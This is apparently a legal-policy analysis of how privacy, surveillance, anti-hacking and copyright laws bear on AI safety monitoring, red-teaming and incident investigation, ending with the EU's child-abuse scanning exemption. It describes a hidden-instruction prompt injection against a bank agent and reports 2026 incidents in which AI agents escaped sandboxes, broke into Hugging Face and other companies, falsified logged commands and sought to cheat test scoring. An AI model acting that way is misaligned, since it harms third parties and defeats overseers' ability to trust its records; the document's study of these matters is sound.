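Lobby groups disagree about how far the reform should go. The software industry association BSA wants companies to be able to use any of the GDPR's legal bases for cookies and similar technologies, and opposes requiring consent for low-risk processing such as detecting security threats and fraud. A developer could then justify collecting the list of deleted files by weighing its interests against the user's. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, wants any security exception to have strict limits on purpose, short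 retention and a ban on reuse. A sincere safety team could accept most of these conditions, but EDRi would also ban persistent identifiers under the exception, so a developer could not use one to recognise the same laptop behind several accounts.

Neither side has an official estimate of how much security monitoring the present rule prevents. The Commission published its proposal without an impact assessment, and the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026) records that many governments complained about this.

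### A model that never connects

No change in the law would help a developer see what an agent does if the agent never contacts the developer. Canale and Soulis mention Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run downloaded models on the user's own computer "with no external traffic at all". The company that trained the model gets no log, even if the user would have consented.

| How the agent runs | What the developer receives | Legal barrier in the EU | Technical barrier |
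|---|---|---|---|
| On a laptop, with the model in the cloud | Prompts, fetched text and reported results | Consent for extra local records, unless they are strictly necessary | Local actions that the agent does not report |
| With a local model, in an app that can send records | Whatever the app uploads | Consent, unless the upload is strictly necessary | The user can disconnect or block the app |
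| With a downloaded model, offline | Nothing | None that matters | No connection |

A developer could include a monitor in the software it distributes with a model, but users who have the weights can run them with other software. Users of connected agents can often avoid a particular developer too, because many agents let the user switch to another company's model by changing one setting. Many also let the user send requests through a relay, a server that forwards them from an unrelated address.

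An employer can inspect its own laptops, so it may find a local model that network monitoring would miss. But Canale and Soulis's detector does not detect agents running in WSL 2, a Linux environment inside Windows. When someone uses a local model on a private computer, there is no employer to inspect it.

Other organisations may still hold some evidence. If a user emails a bank a fraudulent letter written by an offline model, the bank has the letter. But there may be no record outside the user's computer when the model helps him plan an experiment that he carries out in his garage. Developers of downloadable models therefore have to rely mainly on what they test and remove before they publish the weights.

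### Robots, wearables and surveillance devices

A household robot or a wearable assistant records its surroundings as well as its user. In Australia, each state and territory has its own law on surveillance devices. The New South Wales Surveillance Devices Act 2007 restricts devices that listen, film, track someone's location or monitor a computer. An individual who breaks the rule on listening devices can go to prison for up to five years. Victoria's Surveillance Devices Act 1999 has a similar structure but differs on points that matter for safety logs.

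| Activity | New South Wales | Victoria |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a private conversation in which you take part | Needs the consent of all the main speakers, or another exception | Generally allowed |
| Filming inside a home | Generally allowed if the occupier agrees | Needs the consent of everyone in a private activity, if you are not taking part |
| Tracking a person | Needs that person's consent | Needs that person's consent |

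Suppose a robot in a Sydney home spills boiling water on a guest, and the developer wants the sound and video from the minute before the accident. The owner accepted the developer's terms of service, but the guests did not. Under the New South Wales Act, the owner's permission is probably enough for the video, because the camera rule mainly concerns people who enter or interfere with property without permission. It is not enough for the sound if the guests were talking privately to each other. In Melbourne, the owner's permission may not be enough for the video either.

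The New South Wales Act protects words that one person speaks to another, and a robot is not a person. If a guest told the robot to bring the kettle, the developer could probably keep the order. But suppose one guest said to another, "I could do with that kettle", and the robot mistook this for an order. The developer would need the remark to understand the accident, but it was part of a private conversation.

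In New South Wales, one exception allows a participant to record a conversation without everyone's consent, provided the recording is not made to be shared with people outside the conversation. A log that the robot automatically uploads for safety review would not qualify. Another exception covers recordings that are reasonably necessary to protect a participant's lawful interests. Someone recording a threat could rely on it, but a developer would have trouble justifying months of recorded dinner conversations on the chance that the robot might later have an accident.

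The guests can consent, and may do so implicitly if they see a clear notice and keep talking. A notice at the front door might be enough for a dinner party, but it works less well for a wearable assistant, because the wearer would have to warn every shop worker, colleague and stranger on the train. In Victoria, the wearer may record her own conversations, but the Act separately restricts passing on recordings of private ones. So she could record her appointment with a doctor and still break the law by letting the device send the recording to its developer. Exceptions for the public interest and for lawful interests might cover a report of a serious malfunction, but probably not routine uploads.

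A developer can avoid much of this by choosing the robot's sensors carefully. Logs of its motor commands, grip force and distance from people contain no conversation, and would often show why it dropped a kettle. The robot could store sound only on the device and overwrite it every few minutes unless there was an accident. Even a few minutes of sound is a recording, so this reduces the legal risk but doesn't remove it.

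### Testing a system without permission

Outside researchers who test an AI system without permission may break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law of 1986. The Act imposes criminal and civil liability for accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access" (Cotter, 2026, *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI*). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter files or folders that are off-limits, but not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. The Ninth Circuit has been stricter about people who get around technical barriers, and in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) it found a company liable after it evaded a block on its IP addresses.

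Most tests of a chatbot's safeguards should be fairly safe under these rulings. A researcher with an ordinary account who persuades a chatbot to explain something it should refuse may break the terms of service, but she has not entered a closed part of the computer. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that academics would not violate the Act merely by creating fake accounts on job websites, against the sites' terms, to test for discrimination. The researcher faces more legal risk if she returns under another name after the developer has banned her and told her in writing to stay away.

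Testing an agent is riskier because the agent may have access to other people's data. Suppose the researcher opens an account at an American bank and sends its agent a complaint about a fee, with a hidden instruction to list its last five cases. If the agent obeys, she receives the records of five strangers. Those records were off-limits to her, so the bank could argue that she used the agent to break into its systems. She could avoid this by building a similar agent on the same model and giving it invented customer records, but she would learn little about the safeguards the bank had added.

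The US Justice Department would probably not prosecute her. In May 2022 it told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use the results mainly to improve security or safety. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop the bank from suing her. It also mentions only security flaws. A hidden instruction that exposes customers' records is clearly a security flaw, but the policy may not cover tests of whether a model discriminates against applicants or helps someone grow bacteria.

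A researcher may also need permission from more than one company. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser agent that logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and shops for them. Amazon alleges that Comet was not authorised to enter the accounts, and that Perplexity changed the software to get around Amazon's barriers. Perplexity answers that the agent acts at the customer's direction. Cotter concludes that a user's permission may not be a complete defence. If so, a researcher who tests a browser agent on real websites could be liable to the websites even if the agent's developer invited the test.

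### Breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to a researcher who breaks the encryption on a robot to see how its safety system works, even if she bought the robot. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. An existing exemption allows good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, or on other computers with their owner's permission.

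In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a new exemption for testing generative AI systems for bias and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported protection for such work, but the Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed its advice. The Office acknowledged that the research was important but found that the obstacles came mostly from the companies that control AI services rather than from section 1201. A company can close a researcher's account for breaking its terms without relying on copyright law. The Office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

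The decision partly reassures researchers, because it implies that much ordinary testing by prompt does not circumvent a digital lock. It is less helpful to someone who examines a device. The security exemption probably protects the robot's owner if she breaks its encryption to find out whether a stranger can take control of it, but probably not if she wants to find out whether it treats disabled visitors differently. The exemptions also cover only breaking a lock, so she may not be allowed to give other researchers the tool she used. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

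### Safe harbours for AI researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two for AI research in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly (the legal safe harbour), and not to suspend these researchers' accounts for breaking usage rules (the technical one). The technical safe harbour matters at least as much in practice, because a developer can end a study within minutes by closing an account, without going to court.

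The main difficulty is telling a researcher from an attacker, because both may send hundreds of prompts about bacteria. Longpre and his colleagues suggested that developers could let independent bodies, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, or offer a fair appeal to those they suspend. Advance approval would give the safety team a list of accounts to treat differently, though a criminal might try to steal one. An appeal would protect researchers with no university affiliation, but their work could stop for weeks while they waited for a decision. Under either arrangement, the developer could keep monitoring the accounts and could still catch a researcher who used the model to plan a real attack.

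Companies have since adopted some of this by contract. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a *Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. This addresses the CFAA, because access that the owner has authorised is not a crime under it. The safe harbor can also cover research into harmful outputs that the Justice Department's policy may not cover. Britain has gone further in one area by creating a statutory defence for testing AI models.

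A company's contractual promise not to sue protects a researcher only against that company. In the test of the American bank, the developer's promise would not stop the bank from suing her. The bank could make a similar promise, but neither company could waive the rights of the five customers whose records the agent revealed. She would be safest testing a copy of the bank's agent that had the real safeguards but invented customer records. The bank would have to provide that copy, and researchers who test without permission do not have its cooperation.

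## What recent frontier incidents required investigators to see

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. To find out what had happened, investigators had to read prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and data the models had taken from strangers. The older laws restrict access to such records, so the two cases help show how much those laws obstruct safety monitoring in practice.

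### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells, and the other was a research model that it did not intend to release. It ran both as agents in a sandbox that should have had no open connection to the internet, and switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped the sandbox, found login credentials that people had left exposed online, and used them to enter Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

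Investigators needed records from both Hugging Face and OpenAI to identify the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions outside forensic specialists and a report to law enforcement. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on a third company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

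The Stored Communications Act did not obstruct this match, because neither company had to show the other a user's messages. The files in the outside account were public, so OpenAI could copy them without asking the company that stored them. If they had been private, that company would have needed the account holder's consent or another exception to disclose them. Hugging Face could justify its report to the police more easily than most providers, because it was protecting its own property.

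Metadata could have revealed the break-in, but the investigators needed to read the agents' messages and reasoning to find out why the agents had done it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The investigators read more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning text. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and some 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

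The records contained some information about outsiders. One agent collected the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, and others copied rows from private datasets and a private file from a user's account. According to Elastic, a security company, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to test challenges in five datasets. But the agents also got into Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so the transcripts may include messages between its employees. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

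OpenAI gave its outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the three investigators access to unredacted transcripts. It set the dates and questions they could examine, and could remove any non-public information from what they published. To protect its intellectual property, it let them quote only 30 passages of the models' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues believe that, except where they note otherwise, these redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

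Their other difficulties were technical. Many transcripts were missing small parts, and in about 7% an agent had made the log show a different command from the one it ran. A chain of hashes would not have exposed this, because the entries were already false when the company stored them. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

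Safety filters also hindered the investigations. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, which refused tasks involving malware. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. The METR team encountered the same filters at OpenAI, which switched them off for the team. The filters were company policy, and they caused more trouble for Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, than for METR, which was investigating the attacker.

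OpenAI had access to the relevant records throughout the longest delay, but the managers responsible for incidents did not understand what the agents' messages meant. One of its teams saw agents reach the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided that the test could continue.

### The three incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. In each case the model was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

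In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred database rows. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then used. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

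The transcripts, which Anthropic held, were the main evidence. Their reasoning text shows how the three models' behaviour differed. Opus recognised that it was in a real system and carried on, while Mythos suspected the same but then concluded that it wasn't. A log of network connections would have shown the three break-ins but not this difference.

Investigators could have missed these incidents if test logs had been kept only briefly or selectively. The earliest took place in April, at least 84 days before the review began, so a 30-day retention limit would have erased its transcript. The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who picked 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six.

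Anthropic does not say whether the database rows described people. If they did, its transcripts became a second copy of those people's data, and where the GDPR applies, Anthropic would need a legal basis to keep or share it. But the victim may need those transcripts to comply with the GDPR itself, because a company that learns of a breach of personal data must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, so they depended on its records to find out what they had lost.

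Irregular worked with Anthropic on the review and is also investigating separately. Anthropic also discussed an independent review in which METR would see all the transcripts. This was still a plan a month later, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others for now to protect the affected organisations.

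The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants to go further, with a law that would make companies publish what engineers asked of their agents and what the agents did. Full publication would have exposed the stolen credentials and private data to everyone. Inspection by a few outsiders avoids that, but in both cases the company under investigation chose the outsiders.

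### Why privacy law was not the obstacle

Anthropic does not name any law that obstructed its investigation, and neither does OpenAI in its account of its response. The limits that Wijk and colleagues describe come from scope, intellectual property and the volume of data. This is fairly weak evidence that no law obstructed the investigators, because companies are unlikely to publish their lawyers' advice in a technical report.

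The older laws on privacy, wiretapping, labour and devices had little to apply to in these incidents. The companies and their partners had written the tasks, so the transcripts were not customers' communications. OpenAI ran all the agents on the message board and could consent to reading their messages. The sandbox belonged to the developer or its partner, so nobody had to search an outsider's device. Labour law could have mattered if the investigators had examined staff data to learn why particular employees let the test continue in June, but OpenAI's investigation process was outside their remit.

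### What developers must report

Several newer laws require developers to know what their models have done. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

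| Rule | What it covers | Deadline for the first report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | Voluntary |
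| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Companies that follow the code also provide the chain of events and a root cause analysis, and keep the documentation for at least five years. A developer could hardly provide either without transcripts. But a voluntary code is not a legal obligation under the GDPR, so it does not in itself justify keeping personal data.

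California's definition of an incident mostly requires death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, and there is no sign that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models hurt anyone. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking rather than the falsification of logs, so the agents' fake commands arguably met the first part of this definition, though the investigators found only small-scale experiments.

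The deadlines generally run from when the developer discovers the incident or establishes that it has happened, so they may never begin for a company that doesn't read its logs. If the time is counted from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, its public disclosure a day later was quick. A regulator who thought it should be counted from the warnings in May or June would consider the disclosure slow.

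OpenAI has used the EU procedure in another case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes agents that took over a dormant website in the spring and used it to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

### Does the AI Act cover internal tests?

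The research model that did most of the hacking was never on the market, and it is disputed whether Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to it. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) traces the problem to the Act's definitions, which exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before release and define a provider largely as someone who puts a model on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

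Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, replies that companies cannot assume the Act excludes whatever they keep in-house. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had already analysed four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internally deployed models under the Act, along with the objections to them. One of the Act's recitals gives this side some support. It exempts a developer's own model only if the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's products might not qualify. A prototype in a sandbox fits the exemption better, unless it breaks into someone's account, which could affect that person's rights.

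Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A test that reaches the live internet by accident is hard to describe that way. The argument that a test fits the definition would be stronger if internet access were deliberate, as it was when Britain's AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions online.

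The exemption is weakest for models that are already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. If OpenAI had released it in the EU before the tests, the company could not easily describe them as pre-release testing. The same question arises for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and the answer depends on when each was released and tested. The Act may therefore cover a small part of the Hugging Face attack but not the model that led it.

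The European Commission has not accepted that internal tests are beyond its reach. Its AI Office sent its first requests for information to developers of the most advanced models in August, and the Commission convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss losses of control. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient. Nemko Digital points out that a request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

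Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. It had asked for more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected organisations in the EU. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would not have to show that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

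The outcome of the dispute determines whether the Commission can demand transcripts or must rely on what a company volunteers. American states have used general powers that do not depend on the AI Act's definitions. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general later subpoenaed it.

### The same records in four settings

Both companies were investigating their own tests. The table compares that setting with three others, using the laws from earlier sections.

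| Setting | Older laws that apply | Law blocks a needed record | Law only slows access | The obstacle is something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal use | GDPR, labour law | Rarely | Works council agreement in Germany, consultation in France | Unread logs, trade secrecy, doubt about the AI Act's scope |
| Enterprise customers | Secrecy duties, GDPR, labour law, wiretap law | Calls with Californians who have not consented; a few protected documents | Contracts, customer approval, works councils | Zero data retention, which leaves the developer without the text |
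| Consumers | Stored Communications Act, GDPR, device-access law | Chats for an outside evaluator, or for a US agency without an emergency or warrant; extra records from an EU user's device without consent | Warrants, deletion requests, the GDPR's balancing test | Company thresholds for telling the police, as at Tumbler Ridge; offline models |
| Outside evaluation | Anti-hacking law, copyright law, Stored Communications Act | Other people's data on live systems; real users' chats without an exception | Negotiating permission and redactions | Trade secrecy, limits on scope, account bans |

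If the 1,200 agents had been working for ChatGPT's consumers in the United States, OpenAI could still have read the transcripts, but it would have needed an exception in the Stored Communications Act to show 1,300 of them to METR. The exception for protecting a provider's own property would fit the agents' attack on OpenAI's network better than their attack on Hugging Face, although the same transcripts might describe both.

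If the customers had been businesses with zero data retention, OpenAI might have had its alerts and network logs but no transcripts. Under Private Safety Processing, selected text would have been in each customer's storage. An investigator would have had to ask every customer for its part of the conversation, and a hospital or law firm could have had good reason to refuse.

When an outside company tests a developer's model, the evidence can be split between the two companies. Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Companies can agree by contract, before testing starts, who will keep each log and who will read it. No privacy law prevents such an agreement when the test uses fictional people and stays inside its sandbox.

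Trade secrecy differs from the other obstacles because it lets a developer withhold information but does not forbid disclosure. OpenAI could have let METR publish all of the more than 100 passages of reasoning, except anything that would have exposed a third party. Only OpenAI could waive that secrecy, and unless a law such as the AI Act or a subpoena compels disclosure, a developer can limit the next investigation as much as it likes.

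## Exemptions already enacted, and what happened when one lapsed

When an older law blocks a record that a safety team needs, legislators can write an exemption. They have already exempted several kinds of work that resemble safety monitoring. One EU exemption lets message services scan for child sexual abuse material, and companies have twice had to decide whether to keep scanning without it.

### How scanning lost its legal basis

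Email and chat companies look for abuse material in two main ways. Hash matching compares each image with a database of known abuse images. The hashes in tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA stay similar when someone slightly alters the picture, unlike the cryptographic hashes that protect a log. Companies also use classifiers to look for new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them.

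Only the GDPR governed this scanning until 20 December 2020, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026). From 21 December, the European Electronic Communications Code's wider definition of communications services brought chat apps, webmail and internet calls under Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive, without any change to that article's wording.

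NCMEC (2022), the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, called this an "unintended result". Legislators may have overlooked it when they agreed the Code in 2018, but the EU institutions knew about it before it took effect. According to the BBC's *Facebook child abuse detection hit by new EU rules*, the Council of the EU warned in October 2020 that companies would have to stop scanning unless a new law was in force by 21 December. A parliamentary committee approved a draft exemption on 7 December, but Parliament and the governments did not agree on a text by the end of the year.

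Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU. In *Changes to Facebook Messaging Services in Europe*, Salla (2020) wrote for the company that the directive prohibited using messaging data to detect child abuse material "and other forms of harm". She said Facebook also wanted to resume analysing metadata, since the directive protects that too. WhatsApp, another Facebook service, was unaffected because end-to-end encryption already prevented the company from reading its messages.

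Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Roblox and Yubo kept scanning. In a joint statement, they called the law ambiguous and said continuing was the only responsible approach. Snap also continued. The episode is a rare natural test of ICLE's claim that unclear law makes firms hold back from monitoring. One large company held back, while at least six others accepted the legal risk.

### Where the 58% figure comes from

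NCMEC compared the EU-related reports of abuse it received from technology companies before and after 21 December 2020. Reports fell by 46% in the first three weeks, 51% in the first six and 58% in the first 18, which ended in late April 2021. Campaigners and lawyers often cite the 58% figure.

Later accounts describe the figure differently. *EU Failure on Child Safety*, by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, applies it to "EU-based services". Freshfields' *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026) applies it to EU-based accounts. NCMEC's own term is "EU-related" reports, and most of the companies that sent them were American.

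The figure counts reports, so it does not measure how much abuse took place, how many children the police identified or how many offenders courts convicted. NCMEC acknowledges that many factors affect the numbers, but believes the change in the law caused the fall. Its annual figures support this, because reports from the rest of the world rose while those from the EU fell.

| NCMEC's count | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
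|---|---|---|---|
| Reports worldwide | 21,751,085 | 29,397,681 | +35% |
| Reports made available to EU countries | 1,046,350 | 555,831 | −47% |
| Images, videos and other files in those EU reports | 4,265,151 | 1,783,478 | −58% |
| EU share of all reports | 4.81% | 1.89% | −61% |

The table contains another 58%, for files over the whole year, which is easy to confuse with the better-known figure. The BBC probably confused files with reports when it wrote that NCMEC had received more than 52 million reports in the first nine months of 2020, since that is more than twice the number of reports NCMEC received in the full year.

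Reports about private messages probably fell by more than 58%, because that figure also covers reports to NCMEC about other content, such as public posts. Facebook continued to scan that content, so reports about it probably fell less, if at all.

The figure also mostly reflects Facebook's decision to stop, because the overwhelming majority of the EU reports came from Facebook, according to the BBC. If Facebook had continued and the other companies had stopped, the same legal change would have affected the count much less.

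### Five years of temporary permission

The EU adopted its exemption on 14 July 2021. Companies had wanted a looser text. In February of that year, Facebook's *Position on the draft Interim CSAM derogation* (2021) said that unresolved problems in the draft would make it harder for web-based services to continue their voluntary detection.

The regulation was meant to last three years while legislators negotiated a permanent law, which the European Commission proposed in May 2022. The original proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Opponents called it "Chat Control", and the negotiations stalled. In 2024 the EU extended the temporary regulation to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by another two years.

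On 11 March 2026, Parliament voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for a shorter and narrower extension that would have ended in August 2027 (Agence Europe, *European Parliament approves Commission’s proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation*). The governments wanted the full two years without changes, and the talks failed on 16 March (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*, 2026). On 26 March, Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026). The exemption therefore lapsed after 3 April.

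### What happened during the 2026 lapse

On 4 April, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue to scan for child sexual abuse material. Manaud's *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material* reports that the Commission refused to comment on whether this was legal. The Commission said that scanning was the only way to find out about the abuse, but that protecting children should not depend on "autonomous business decisions by companies".

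*Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that the companies relied on other legal grounds, such as the Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. Both grounds are weak. The Digital Services Act expressly leaves the ePrivacy Directive in force. Terms of service can at most establish the consent of a company's own customers, while the directive requires the consent of everyone in the conversation. Someone who writes to a Gmail address from another provider, for example, has not accepted Google's terms.

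Germany's federal police, the BKA, had warned of a "drastic decline" in reports, and the head of the EU police agency Europol had also expressed grave concern, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. But in June the BKA told Meister that it was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month from NCMEC. The number had fallen slightly, but it had often fluctuated before, and the BKA could not establish a concrete link to the lapse.

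osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse* gives a different impression. It reports that the BKA's president, Holger Münch, told the press that NCMEC reports had decreased noticeably. The two accounts agree that reports fell but not on how much. Meister's is probably more reliable, because he published the BKA's written answer in full and the answer contradicts the BKA's own earlier warning.

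These figures cover only Germany. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) announced new data in May, but the data end in December 2025, before the lapse. The German count is therefore much less complete than the measure NCMEC published in 2021.

The most likely reason for the difference between the two periods is that Facebook stopped scanning in 2020, while its parent company, Meta, continued in 2026. The directive's confidentiality rule was the same both times. Meta may also have had less scanning to lose in 2026, because it had begun to encrypt Messenger chats end to end by default in December 2023 and could no longer scan those in transit. The German figures do not show what would happen if Meta stopped scanning on legal advice.

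### The case against the exemption

Meister concludes from the German figures that the exemption is unnecessary, since companies scanned without it. This is a fair reply to those who predicted a collapse, but it assumes that companies will keep doing something that may be illegal. Large companies can bear that risk more easily than small ones. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (anoni.net, 2026) cites leaked minutes of a November meeting in which the Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty kept some providers from searching on a large scale across the EU.

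A second objection is that many reports are inaccurate. Only slightly more than half of the reports that the BKA receives from NCMEC are relevant to a crime under German law. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, calls the rest false reports and says that they intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular. The BKA receives more than 10,000 reports a month, so several thousand a month in Germany alone involve no crime.

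But a report can be irrelevant to German prosecutors even if the software made no mistake, for example because the two countries' laws differ. NCMEC had a similar dispute with the Swiss police, who said just under a tenth of its reports were relevant. NCMEC's analysts re-examined the images and videos in its 2020 reports to Switzerland and estimated that at least 63% of the image-based reports contained graphic abuse material. Neither side is neutral, and the gap between their figures is too large to attribute to software errors without knowing how each side counted.

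The most fundamental objection is that scanning affects everyone's private messages, although hardly any of them are suspects. According to the regulation's own recitals, voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users, so it must be necessary and proportionate. The German civil-liberties group Digitale Gesellschaft points out that the Commission did not clearly answer in its own assessment whether mass scanning is proportionate. In negotiations on the permanent law, Parliament wants to limit searches to specific users and known material, and to require prior approval.

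Police can answer this objection only with evidence that the reports help them find children and offenders. The number of reports does not provide that evidence, whether it falls by 58% or barely changes.

### Regulation 2026/1881

The EU restored the exemption in the summer through an unusual procedure. The governments adopted the text as their own first-reading position on 2 July and sent it to Parliament for a second reading. Parliament then needed a majority of all its members (361 of 720) to reject or amend the text, so the 311 votes that defeated the extension in March would not have been enough. Parliament adopted its position on 9 July, and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported the governments' final approval two weeks later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 entered into force on 31 July and applies until 3 April 2028.

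The regulation suspends Article 5(1) and the directive's rule on traffic data for one purpose, which is to detect, report and remove online child sexual abuse. It does not cover audio or end-to-end encrypted messages. It also does not provide a legal basis under the GDPR, so a company still has to find one, such as legitimate interests. The main conditions are:

- The company must use the least intrusive technology available. Software that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out what the message is about.
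- The company must assess the effects on privacy and consult its data protection authority before it uses a technology. Companies that were already scanning have a transition period of eight months.
- A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it.
- The company must tell users that it relies on the exemption and give them a way to complain.
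- It must delete data immediately if it finds nothing suspicious. It may keep data about a suspected case for at most 12 months.
- It must publish its error rates and the number of cases it finds every year.

From July 2027, member states must also publish how many reports they received, how many children they identified and how many offenders they convicted. These numbers could settle part of the argument about whether scanning works, but they will not show what would have happened without it.

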